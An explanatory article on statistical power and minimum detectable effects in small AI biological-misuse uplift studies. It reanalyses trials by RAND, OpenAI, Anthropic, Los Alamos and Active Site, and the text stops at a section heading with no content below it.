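# Statistical power and minimum detectable effects in small AI uplift studies

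## What an uplift study tests and how statistical power is calculated

An uplift study is an experiment that measures uplift, the improvement in people's performance on a task caused by access to an AI system. Researchers give some participants the AI system and others only ordinary resources such as the internet, then compare the results. AI developers and governments use these studies partly to judge whether a model would help a person with little training do serious harm, for example with a biological agent. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the word "uplift" is slightly misleading, because not every study finds an improvement.

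Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. It depends heavily on the number of participants. Most uplift studies on biological misuse have had between ten and about 150 participants, which is few enough that they could miss a worrying effect.

### A two-arm study and its test

In a hypothetical uplift study, 50 volunteers with no laboratory training each spend a day writing a plan for a standard laboratory procedure. The researchers randomly assign 25 to the AI arm, where they may use a chatbot and the internet, and 25 to the internet-only arm. Graders score each plan from 0 to 100 without knowing which arm it came from. Before seeing any data, the researchers choose the average score as their primary outcome, the one result they will use for the main test. The AI arm averages 50 points and the internet-only arm averages 40. The standard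 deviation within each arm is 20 points, so roughly two thirds of people score within 20 points of their arm's average.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which people with no biology-lab experience attempted a complex procedure. Some used ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the others used only the internet.

The ten-point gap might come from the chatbot, or it might come from random assignment, if the abler volunteers happened to be placed in the AI arm. The standard analysis starts from the null hypothesis, which here is that access to the AI system makes no difference to the average score. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption in the analysis were true. In the invented study, it is about 0.08.

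That does not mean there is an 8% chance that the chatbot is useless. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot give the probability that the hypothesis is true. The mistake is very common. A systematic review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found it and related misreadings even among people with advanced statistical training.

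Researchers compare the p-value with a significance level, or alpha, which they set in advance. Alpha is the probability of declaring an effect when there is none, and it is usually 5%. The p-value in the invented study is 0.08, which is above 0.05, so the researchers do not declare an effect.

A confidence interval gives more information than a single significance test. One way to build a 95% interval is to test every possible effect size and keep those that the test does not reject at the 5% level. For the invented study, the interval runs from about −1 to 21 points. If many teams ran valid studies and computed intervals this way, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The 95% describes the method's performance over many studies, because any single interval either contains the true effect or does not.

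The discussion so far has assumed a two-sided test, which checks for a difference in either direction and allots a 2.5% risk of a false alarm to each. A one-sided test checks only for improvement and allots the full 5% to that direction. On the same data, the one-sided p-value is about 0.04, which is statistically significant. Because the choice of test can change the conclusion, researchers have to make it before they see the scores. In *Power calculation for causal inference in social science*, a manual for people who evaluate development programmes, Djimeu and Houndolo (2016) argue that a one-sided test should be justified by prior knowledge about the expected effect, not by the wish for a smaller sample. There is a decent case for a one-sided test in misuse studies, because finding that the chatbot made people perform worse would usually lead to the same decision as finding that it made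 no difference. The case is weaker if the researchers also want to learn whether the AI system misleads its users.

### The minimum detectable effect

Economics handbooks define the minimum detectable effect as the smallest true effect that has a stated chance, usually 80%, of producing a statistically significant result. *Power calculations*, a guide from J-PAL, a research centre for randomized trials, takes this definition from a 1995 paper by Bloom. Deriving the minimum detectable effect for a difference between two averages takes four steps.

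A power calculation starts with the standard error of the gap between the two groups' average scores, which is the typical distance between the observed gap and the true one. If individual scores have standard deviation σ and each group has n scores, each average has variance σ²/n. The gap between two independent averages has twice that variance, so its standard error is σ × √(2/n). In the invented study, that is 20 × √(2/25), or 5.7 points.

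Under the null hypothesis, the observed gap follows a bell curve centered on zero, and only 5% of the curve lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a gap is therefore statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction.

If there is a true effect, the observed gap scatters around that effect instead of around zero. When the true effect equals the significance threshold, the observed gap exceeds the threshold only half the time. For the gap to exceed it 80% of the time, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre.

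Adding the two distances gives 2.80 standard errors. Dividing by σ turns the answer into a standardized effect, the difference between the two averages as a multiple of the standard deviation of individual scores:

minimum detectable effect = (z for alpha + z for power) × √(2/n)

Here n is the number of people per arm, z for alpha is 1.96 (or 1.645 for a one-sided test), and z for 80% power is 0.84. The one-sided multiplier is 2.49.

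The formula slightly overstates the power of very small studies because it treats σ as known, when researchers must estimate it from the same few scores. The t distribution, which has fatter tails than the bell curve, accounts for that extra uncertainty. With five people per arm, it raises the two-sided significance threshold from 1.96 to 2.31 standard errors. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* recommends the t distribution for groups of fewer than 30. The table gives results using both distributions, for 80% power at the 5% level.

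| Participants per arm | Two-sided, normal | Two-sided, t | One-sided, normal | One-sided, t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.77 | 2.02 | 1.57 | 1.72 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.11 | 1.16 |
| 25 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

With 25 participants per arm, the smallest effect the invented study can reliably detect is about 0.81 standard deviations, or 16 points. If the chatbot's true effect is 10 points, the study's power, or its chance of detecting that effect, is only 41%.

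Standardized effects are easier to picture as two overlapping bell curves of scores, one for each arm. At an effect of 0.5 (10 points in the example), the curves share about 80% of their area. If one person is picked at random from each arm, the AI user has the higher score 64% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. At an effect of 1.0, the curves still share 62% of their area, the AI user scores higher in 76% of such pairs, and about one AI user in six scores below the internet-only average. Scientifically Sound's *Cohen's d* (2017) also notes that many individuals go against the pattern even when the effect is one that textbooks call large. An effect of 2.0, roughly what five people per arm can detect, would be noticeable almost without statistics, since the AI user scores higher in 92% of pairs.

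The textbook labels for effect sizes (0.2 for small, 0.5 for medium, 0.8 for large) are little help in deciding which effects matter. J-PAL notes that they come from social psychology experiments on undergraduates. Whether an improvement of half a standard deviation on a planning task is alarming depends on what people can do once they reach that level.

The minimum detectable effect is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many participants. With 25 people per arm it is 0.79, with 100 it is 0.40, and with 400 it is 0.20. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* solves the formula for sample size instead and finds that detecting an effect of 0.5 requires 63 people per group, or 64 by the exact t calculation, and an effect of 0.2 requires about 393.

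These figures also assume that the arms are the same size and that all participants stick to their assigned arm. An uneven split reduces power somewhat. Participants who don't stick to their arm can reduce it much more, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that internet-only participants may use commercial AI tools after hours. J-PAL corrects for this by dividing the minimum detectable effect by the difference between the two arms' rates of actual use. If 90% of the AI arm and 20% of the internet-only arm use the chatbot, the difference is 0.7. The invented study's minimum detectable effect then rises from 16 points to 23, and getting it back to 16 would take about twice as many people.

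### When the outcome is success or failure

Many uplift studies count how many people complete a task. The share of the internet-only arm that succeeds is the base rate, here p₀, and the share of the AI arm is p₁. A yes-or-no result has variance p(1 − p), so the matching formula is:

minimum detectable difference = (z for alpha + z for power) × √([p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / n)

Since p₁ appears on both sides, one solves the equation by trial and error. With 25 people per arm and a base rate of 20%, a two-sided test has 80% power only if the AI system raises success to about 56%. With 75 per arm, it must still raise success to about 40%, double the base rate. The approximation is less accurate when only a few people succeed.

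Djimeu and Houndolo offer a shortcut that uses the base rate's variance for both arms. With 25 people per arm, it puts the lowest detectable success rate in the AI arm at 52% instead of 56%. The shortcut is optimistic here because the variance of a success rate grows as the rate approaches one half, so an AI arm that does better also has a higher variance than the shortcut assumes.

The number of participants needed rises quickly as the difference to be detected gets smaller. *The impact of a multifaceted intervention to reduce potentially inappropriate prescribing*, a hospital trial, required a calculated 229 patients in each group to detect a fall from 30% to 20%, even with a one-sided test.

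### What a non-significant result leaves open

The invented study had a p-value of 0.08 and an interval from −1 to 21 points. Its result is as compatible with no uplift as with an uplift of 20 points, a full standard deviation, and an uplift of 10 points fits the data best. Reporting that "the AI system provided no uplift" would mean picking one value from a wide range just because it was the one tested. Greenland and colleagues add that noise can hide even large effects in a small study.

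In *Quick guide to power calculations*, Doyle distinguishes finding no evidence of an effect from finding evidence of no effect, and warns that funders and the media confuse the two. Doyle worries that an inconclusive trial will cause a useful social programme to be dropped. In studies of AI misuse, the same confusion leads to false reassurance, because a finding of no uplift counts in favour of releasing a model. A developer who ran a tiny study would be quite likely to get a reassuring result whether or not the model provided uplift.

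The summary of the pilot with ChatGPT o1 states that the study lacked the power to yield statistically significant results, and argues that future work should concentrate on how uplift happens. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that every report on an uplift experiment make clear what the experiment did and did not have the power to detect. To claim that an effect is small, researchers need a test that compares the effect's confidence interval with a limit they set beforehand.

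### Why significant results from small studies run high

Low power also inflates the estimates that reach significance. In the invented study, a gap must reach about 11.4 points to be significant in a two-sided test. If the true uplift is 10 points, every significant result is therefore an overestimate. Over many repetitions, the significant estimates would average about 15 points, one and a half times the true uplift.

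If the true uplift is only 5 points, power falls to 14%, and the significant estimates average about 14 points. A reader who sees only the significant results would find it very hard to tell a 5-point effect from a 10-point one.

In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) use the term "exaggeration ratio" for the average factor by which statistically significant estimates overstate the true effect. At 80% power, where the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero, the ratio is a harmless 1.12. It rises to about 1.4 at 50% power (2 standard errors) and about 2.5 at 17% power (1 standard error). Below about 10% power, significant results also start to point in the wrong direction fairly often.

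Even a large sample can give misleading results if the true effect is small enough. Gelman and Carlin re-examine a survey of 2,972 people in which the share of daughters was 8 percentage points higher among the children of the most attractive parents than among those of the rest, a significant result. Earlier research on sex ratios suggests the true difference is well under one point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from that survey would exaggerate its size about eightfold on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

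van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved the general rule that the relative overstatement falls as power rises. They also proved that, among significant results, the usual confidence interval covers the truth less often than advertised when power is below 50%. So quoting the interval alongside the estimate does not fully repair the damage.

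Selection causes this exaggeration. The invented study's estimates average out to the true value over all repetitions, and the bias appears only when people focus on the significant ones. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) attributes the exaggeration to this selection rather than to the p-value itself, and notes that a stricter significance threshold makes it worse because an estimate has to be larger to pass.

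One objection to the exaggeration ratio is that computing it requires a guess at the true effect, which is what the study was meant to find out. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a reply to Gelman and Carlin, instead recommends the critical effect size, which is the smallest observed effect that would count as significant (11.4 points in the example above), and an estimate corrected for selection for significance. Anyone can work out the critical effect size from the design, but it doesn't show how far a significant estimate is likely to be off. Some outside guess seems unavoidable for that.

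The overstatement can lead the next study to recruit too few people. If a second team takes the 15-point average at face value and plans for a standardized effect of 0.75, the exact t calculation gives a sample size of 29 people per arm. If the true effect is 10 points, the team needed 64 per arm, and its study has less than 50% power. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that effects in the social and behavioural sciences typically shrink by more than half on replication. It advises researchers to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 when they have no better benchmark, which requires between 100 and 176 people per arm at the 5% level.

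## Why uplift studies are small and what effects they can detect

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had worked on uplift studies in fields including biosecurity, cybersecurity and education. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A study with 110 participants split into two equal arms has a minimum detectable effect of about 0.54 standard deviations.

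Studies of biological misuse are mostly smaller than that. The interviews may also have missed some of the smallest studies, since only one interviewee worked at an AI company. Two small studies, from RAND and Los Alamos National Laboratory, have enough published detail for readers to redo the arithmetic.

### RAND: 45 researchers and 12 scores

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a study run at RAND, an American research institute, with the chatbots of summer 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups and planned a biological attack on paper. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot, a different one for each team. Four teams therefore worked without AI and eight with it. They had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours.

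Four biologists and four security experts scored the plans for feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues then took the geometric mean of the biological and operational scores, so that a very low score on either would pull down the overall score. The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the AI teams 3.30 (p = 0.64).

It is easy to overstate how much data this is. The main comparison involved 36 people and 96 ratings, but its sample size is 12, because each team wrote one plan and got one combined score. Statisticians handle this with a correction for grouped data:

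effective sample size = number of people / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of people per team, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that lies between teams. If teammates' results were unrelated, ρ would be 0 and the effective sample size would be all 36 people. When teammates share a single score, ρ is 1 and the effective sample size is 36/3, or 12. Adding graders would make each plan's score more precise but would not reduce the differences between teams. An analyst who mistakenly counted people instead of teams would calculate a minimum detectable effect of about 1.0 standard deviation. A design with four teams in one arm and eight in the other can reliably detect only effects of about 1.9 standard deviations or more, assuming both arms vary equally.

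The published scores give a more exact figure, which accounts for the AI teams' scores being more spread out than the others'. The standard error of the gap is 0.46 points. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point. That is roughly the smallest *observed* gap that would have been significant (2.25 × 0.46), and a true effect of that size would have reached significance only about half the time. For 80% power, the true effect had to be about 1.4 points.

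They also estimated that a sample ten times larger could detect the 0.22-point difference they observed. By the same calculation, 120 teams would detect it only about a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take around 400 teams, or 1,200 people.

The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of 0.8, so the comparison doesn't rule out moderate uplift. Mouton and colleagues nevertheless concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the capability of the models they tested. Walsh (2024) thought that RAND had overstated its results, partly because the study covered only planning. The better support for RAND's conclusion is that no team, with or without AI, produced a plan that the experts rated satisfactory. That evidence comes from the plans' absolute ratings, so it doesn't depend on the study's power to detect a difference between two averages.

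RAND also ran three extra teams, all with chatbots, bringing the total to 45 researchers. Two of these teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was highly experienced with language models and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. However, only four experts graded its plan, and they skipped the group discussion, which tended to lower scores by more than half a point. Mouton and colleagues attributed the team's result mainly to its members' careful reading of the scientific literature, and concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. Such variation between teams lowers a study's power.

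### Los Alamos: ten people in a laboratory

The ChatGPT o1 pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* took place at Los Alamos, a US government laboratory. Ten novices from its staff, five in each arm, attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless materials. Each novice could try twice. Observers watched them throughout, and an expert gave brief help to anyone who got stuck.

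On the first attempt, three of the five AI users finished all three days, compared with one of five in the internet-only arm. After two attempts, four AI users and three internet-only participants had finished. A final chemical test confirmed the intended product for three AI users and two internet-only participants. With five people per arm, one person's result changes an arm's success rate by 20 percentage points, so even a clerical error matters. In the paper's text, the internet-only arm has one success on the second attempt, but the person-by-person table shows two, which matches the total of three.

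None of these gaps comes close to significance. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, two arms of five differ significantly only if their numbers of successes differ by at least four. If the true base rate were 20%, as on the first attempt, even an AI system that made success certain would produce a significant result only 74% of the time, because two or more internet-only participants would succeed on their own the other 26% of the time. At that base rate, the study therefore had no minimum detectable effect at 80% power. If the true success rates were the 20% and 60% seen on the first attempt, its power was about 14%.

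The paper acknowledges this and argues that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies at all, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. It favors detailed records of where people go wrong and how they use the AI system. In its preliminary runs, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. A small sample is enough to show that this happens, and a developer or regulator could act on it.

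But this kind of observation can't show whether there was any uplift, or how much. The authors reply that regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. That seems right for someone designing safeguards, but it is less convincing for a developer deciding whether to release a model, since that is a yes-or-no decision.

The paper also gives a rule of thumb for sample size, which is to divide one by the probability that a determined attacker would give up after a failure. If that probability is 1%, the AI arm should have at least 100 people, so that the study has a chance of seeing successes that happen about 1% of the time. It isn't obvious why the chance of giving up should equal the chance of success. Even if it does, a group of 100 people would have only a 63% chance of including at least one success.

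### The published trials side by side

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group used GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half used the internet alone. Participants answered research questions in sessions of up to five hours. OpenAI acknowledged that the trial could have detected only very large effects.

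Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run several trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. It included one in its May 2025 system card (a developer's report on a model's capabilities and safety tests) for Claude Opus 4. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, says that trial had eight to ten people per group. Anthropic added a virology trial for Claude Opus 4.5 later that year. In April 2026, it reported two more trials for Claude Mythos Preview that drew on 33 biologists with PhDs.

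In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, Esvelt (2025) asked trained biologists to predict the consequences of a threat that was not yet public. Ten used Claude and only two relied on web search.

The largest laboratory trial, from the research group Active Site, randomized 153 novices (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues describe earlier hands-on studies as rare and either brief or limited to ten people or fewer. In a study by the company Scale AI and the nonprofit SecureBio, novices worked through eight sets of computer-based tasks (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*).

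| Trial | Year | AI arm v. internet-only arm | Unit of analysis | Outcome | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 2024 | 8 v. 4 teams | Team | Viability of a plan, 1–9 | 1.4 points (1.6 standard deviations) |
| OpenAI, each cohort | 2024 | 25 v. 25 | Person | Accuracy of answers, 1–10 | 0.81 standard deviations |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 8–10 in each | Person | Graded plan | 1.3–1.5 standard deviations |
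| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 2025 | 5 v. 5 | Person | Completed procedure | None, at a base rate of 20% |
| Esvelt | 2025 | 10 v. 2 | Person | Graded prediction | 2.4 standard deviations |
| Hong and colleagues | 2026 | 77 v. 76 | Person | Completed three core laboratory tasks | A rise from 7% to about 22% |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | 33 in total | Person | Graded protocol or plan | 1.0 standard deviation at best |
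| Zhang, Knight and colleagues | 2026 | — | Answers to tasks | Accuracy on eight task sets | About a twofold improvement |

The last column assumes a two-sided test at the 5% level on a single outcome. OpenAI corrected for testing many outcomes, so its real threshold is higher. The figure for Hong and colleagues uses the success rate they observed in the internet-only arm, which was well below the rate they had planned for. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview assumes that all 33 people took part in one comparison with two equal arms, and any other arrangement would be less sensitive. The figure for Zhang, Knight and colleagues comes from the width of their published confidence interval, so it doesn't require the number of participants.

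Several of these entries are rougher than they should be because developers publish little about their trials. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that model cards often leave out whether participants had a day or a week, or whether the task was an exam or a planning exercise. Paskov and colleagues attribute many of these omissions to safety concerns.

Most of the trials in the table could reliably detect only effects that are large by textbook standards. If a chatbot had raised the average score by half a standard deviation, each trial that compared average scores would usually have failed to detect the effect.

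### Why researchers do not recruit more people

Cost is part of the reason uplift studies are small. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, put its cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, in a post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A trial twice as sensitive would need four times as many people. It would probably cost less than four times as much ($7.6 million), since Righetti notes that most of the costs are fixed.

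Righetti argues that finding talented people, especially excellent operations staff, is a bigger obstacle than finding money. The trial took four people over a year of dedicated work. They had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval and recruit 153 people before the eight-week study could start. For comparison, Righetti estimates that two leading biology benchmarks (sets of test questions for AI models) cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million.

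The comparison slightly favours trials, because researchers can rerun a benchmark on each new model for very little money. Righetti replies that models beat most benchmarks within months, so a benchmark's useful life is short too. The post also advertises jobs at Active Site, which gives its author a reason to stress hiring. Still, $1.9 million is a small sum for a large AI company. If money were the main constraint, the companies' own trials would probably be the biggest, but Anthropic's are among the smallest in the table. Money is more of a constraint for academics, and one practitioner interviewed had recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much.

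Experts are scarce as well as expensive. Walsh reports that OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour. At that rate, five hours each for all 50 would have cost at most $25,000, so fees are unlikely to have limited the sample. The supply of biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience is limited, and a misuse study needs ones willing to spend a day on a disturbing task under supervision. Paskov and colleagues found that researchers sometimes choose a smaller, more carefully selected group to reduce variation or dropout. This can be reasonable because less variation also improves power, but the results then apply to a narrower population.

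Security checks narrow the pool further. OpenAI accepted only US citizens and permanent residents, ran criminal background checks and had everyone sign a confidentiality agreement. The experts also had to work at a secure site, without their phones and with a proctor watching, partly because some were using a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI wrote that most of its costs came from security requirements it could not relax and from the number of people and hours a thorough test needs.

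Laboratory studies take far more of participants' time. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or roughly 150 hours each, in a fully equipped laboratory. The two arms worked in separate rooms, with morning and afternoon shifts so that everyone had a bench. Written tasks can be just as demanding when teams are the unit of analysis. In the RAND study, each of the 12 scores required up to 240 hours of work.

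Even with unlimited money and staff, the risk of teaching participants how to create biological threats would limit sample size. OpenAI deliberately kept its sample small for this reason. It expected to repeat the study and other developers to run their own, so the number of people exposed would keep growing. Quadrupling the sample from 100 to 400 would only halve the minimum detectable effect. OpenAI reduced the danger by using a different biological agent for each task, so that no one could combine the answers into a single plan. Active Site and Los Alamos had people practise on harmless stand-ins, which largely avoids the problem but makes it more debatable whether the results apply to real threats.

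Time also limits the size of studies. Righetti, writing for METR, says that AI companies typically have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of training to deployment. That is enough time for a two-day planning exercise with ten people per arm, but not for a trial on the scale of Active Site's. Even a tiny laboratory study can take a long time. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) mentions that Los Alamos had been testing GPT-4o as a laboratory assistant since July 2024, and the results of the ten-person pilot came out in December 2025.

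Some of these pressures are likely to get worse. According to an outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training, so it now tests whether a model can replace or speed up expert researchers. The reviewers want Anthropic to run more evaluations with human participants, but those participants would now have to be experts, and Righetti expects that some of the most important future trials will need teams of them. A trial that scored 30 teams of three, with 15 teams per arm, would need 90 experts and could reliably detect only effects of about 1.1 standard deviations or more.

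## How the largest wet-lab trial lost its statistical power

Active Site planned its trial to have 90% power, more than the usual 80%, and recruited slightly more people than that required. The trial still could not reliably detect even a tripling of the success rate, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected.

The trial ran from late June to late August 2025 in a wet lab, where people handle cells and chemicals. Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions. The 77 people in the AI arm could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The 76 in the internet-only arm used laptops that blocked AI tools. Participants received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The primary outcome was whether a person completed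 all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning, and production of a harmless virus.

### How the plan arrived at 75 people per arm

Hong and colleagues simulated the three tasks, assuming a success rate for each task in each arm. They cite expert consultation and pilot testing as the basis for their expectations.

| Task | Assumed, internet-only arm | Assumed, AI arm | Observed, internet-only arm |
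|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% |

If success at one task had no bearing on success at another, the chance of completing all three would be the product of the three rates, or 13% for the internet-only arm. But someone who is good at growing cells is probably also good at producing virus in them. Hong and colleagues therefore assumed a correlation (ρ) of 0.40 between those two tasks, which raises the chance of completing both:

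chance of both = p × q + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Here p and q are the success rates for the two tasks. For the internet-only arm, the first term is 0.223 and the second is 0.099, for a total of 0.321. Multiplying by the 58.5% for cloning gives 18.8%, as in the plan. The same steps give 39.4% for the AI arm, one percentage point below the published 40.4%.

The plan used a one-sided test at the 5% level with 90% power, so the z values are 1.645 for alpha and 1.28 for power. Solving the success-rate formula for n gives 73 people per arm. A common variant, which sets the significance threshold using the average success rate of both arms, gives the published 75. This variant would have given 82 with 39.4% in place of 40.4%, and about 87 without the correlation. Hong and colleagues aimed for 160 people in total to allow for dropouts.

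These variations are small compared with the error in the base rate. The assumption for cell culture was nearly right, although the paper describes success at that task as much higher than anticipated. The error was in cloning and virus production, where both success rates were less than a third of what the plan assumed.

The plan assumed that success at cloning would be unrelated to success at the other two tasks. If that had been true, the base rate would have been even lower. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so the 12% who produced virus had completed both. Multiplying that 12% by the 18% who succeeded at cloning gives about 2%, or fewer than two of the 76 internet-only participants. Five completed all three tasks, because success was concentrated in the same few people. Of the nine who produced virus, five also succeeded at cloning.

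Researchers in other fields also tend to overestimate base rates, but usually by less. *Accuracy of Event Rate and Effect Size Estimation in Major Cardiovascular Trials*, a 2024 review, found that 61% of trials had overestimated how often the outcome would occur. The median assumed rate was 11%, compared with an observed rate of 9%. Active Site's assumed base rate was nearly three times the observed one. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that outside forecasters did somewhat better than Active Site, with a median guess of 12%.

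### Nine successes among 153 people

Four of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of 76 in the internet-only arm (6.6%). The risk ratio, the AI arm's success rate divided by the internet-only arm's, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62 (P = 0.759).

That interval is compatible with AI access doing anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to more than doubling it. Active Site acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Two more successes in the AI arm would have moved the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

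The main analysis counted 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures, unless they had already succeeded. Among the 128 who attended regularly, the risk ratio was almost the same, at 0.80, so dropouts do not explain the result.

Hong and colleagues first registered a z-test, which approximates the gap between two success rates with a bell curve. A common textbook rule requires at least five expected successes in each arm for that approximation, and nine successes split between two arms fall just short. The researchers switched to Fisher's exact test, which produced the p-value. This test holds the total at nine successes and calculates how often random assignment alone would place at least four of them in the AI arm, which is about 76% of the time.

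Hong and colleagues chose the new analysis before they learned which participants were in which arm, so they had little opportunity to pick a test that gave a favourable answer. Also before unblinding, they lowered the standard for success at virus production to match what their own staff could achieve with the materials provided.

The switch to Fisher's test reduced power somewhat. Because successes come in whole numbers, the test's false-positive rate is often below the 5% allowed. At a base rate of 6.6% and with arms of this size, it is only about 2%. The AI arm would have needed at least eight of the nine total successes for a significant result.

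### What the trial could still detect

With the observed base rate and a one-sided test, the normal approximation puts the minimum detectable success rate in the AI arm at about 20%. An exact calculation for Fisher's test puts it at about 21%, more than three times the base rate. (The 22% in the earlier table assumes a two-sided test.)

Hong and colleagues report that their remaining power was 36% to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% to detect an odds ratio of 3. The odds ratio is the odds of success in the AI arm divided by the odds in the internet-only arm, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Ratios of 2 and 3 correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17% in the AI arm. They do not say which test their power figures assume, and the figures look somewhat optimistic. The normal approximation gives 34% and 67%, and an exact calculation for the test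 they actually used gives about 24% and just under 60%.

How much the low base rate reduced the trial's power depends on the assumed effect of AI. The planned effect was a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, which is a gain of 21.6 percentage points, an odds ratio of 2.9 and a risk ratio of 2.15. Applied to a base rate of 6.6%, these three measures give different rates with AI.

| Effect carried over from the plan | Success rate in the AI arm | Power with Fisher's test |
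|---|---|---|
| 21.6 percentage points | 28% | Over 95% |
| Odds ratio of 2.9 | 17% | About 55% |
| Risk ratio of 2.15 | 14% | About 35% |

If AI access had raised the success rate by 21.6 percentage points regardless of task difficulty, the low base rate would have *increased* the trial's power, because success rates near zero vary less from sample to sample.

In *Sample Size Calculation*, Tavernier and Giraudeau (2015) simulated how realistic planning errors affect power, using error sizes from published medical trials and aiming for 80% power. Of the trials that compared average scores, 23% ended up with less than 60% power, while none of those with a yes-or-no outcome did. That last result may not apply to a trial like Active Site's, because the simulation held the effect fixed in percentage points, which seems like the wrong assumption for a hard laboratory task. If most novices get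 stuck on steps where the chatbot is little help, the chatbot will probably add fewer points too.

The percentage-point scale also makes the result look more informative. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9, which is hard to reconcile with a difference near the 21.6 points in the plan. But a doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to about 13%, remains possible. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. On the primary outcome alone, that is fair if "substantially" means 15 or 20 more successes per hundred novices, but not if it means twice as many.

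### Two kinds of power calculated after a study

When statisticians warn against calculating power after a study has ended, as they often do, they are objecting to "observed power", the chance that a repeat of the study would be significant if the true effect were the one the study found. Schmidt (2025), in *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*, shows that this only restates the p-value. A result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 always has an observed power of 50%, and a larger p-value always gives a lower figure. Citing low observed power to explain a non-significant result therefore adds no information.

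Schmidt compares two medical results that both have a p-value of 0.71 and an observed power of 7%. The confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.39 to 1.91 in the first and from 0.99 to 1.01 in the second. Observed power does not distinguish the first result, which provides very little information, from the second, which shows that any effect is tiny.

For Active Site's primary outcome, observed power would be about 2%, because the AI arm did slightly worse and the test looked only for improvement. Hong and colleagues instead used the observed base rate to calculate the power to detect odds ratios of 2 and 3, which they chose independently of the observed difference between arms. This power depends on the base rate and the sample size, so it adds information beyond the p-value.

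Schmidt accepts that this kind of calculation is useful for designing the next study, but prefers confidence intervals for interpreting a finished one. That seems right here. Readers can see directly from the interval's upper limit of 2.62 how large a risk ratio the data leave open. The power figures are more useful for explaining why the interval is so wide and estimating how many people a repeat would need.

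### What a larger pilot or a flexible sample size could have changed

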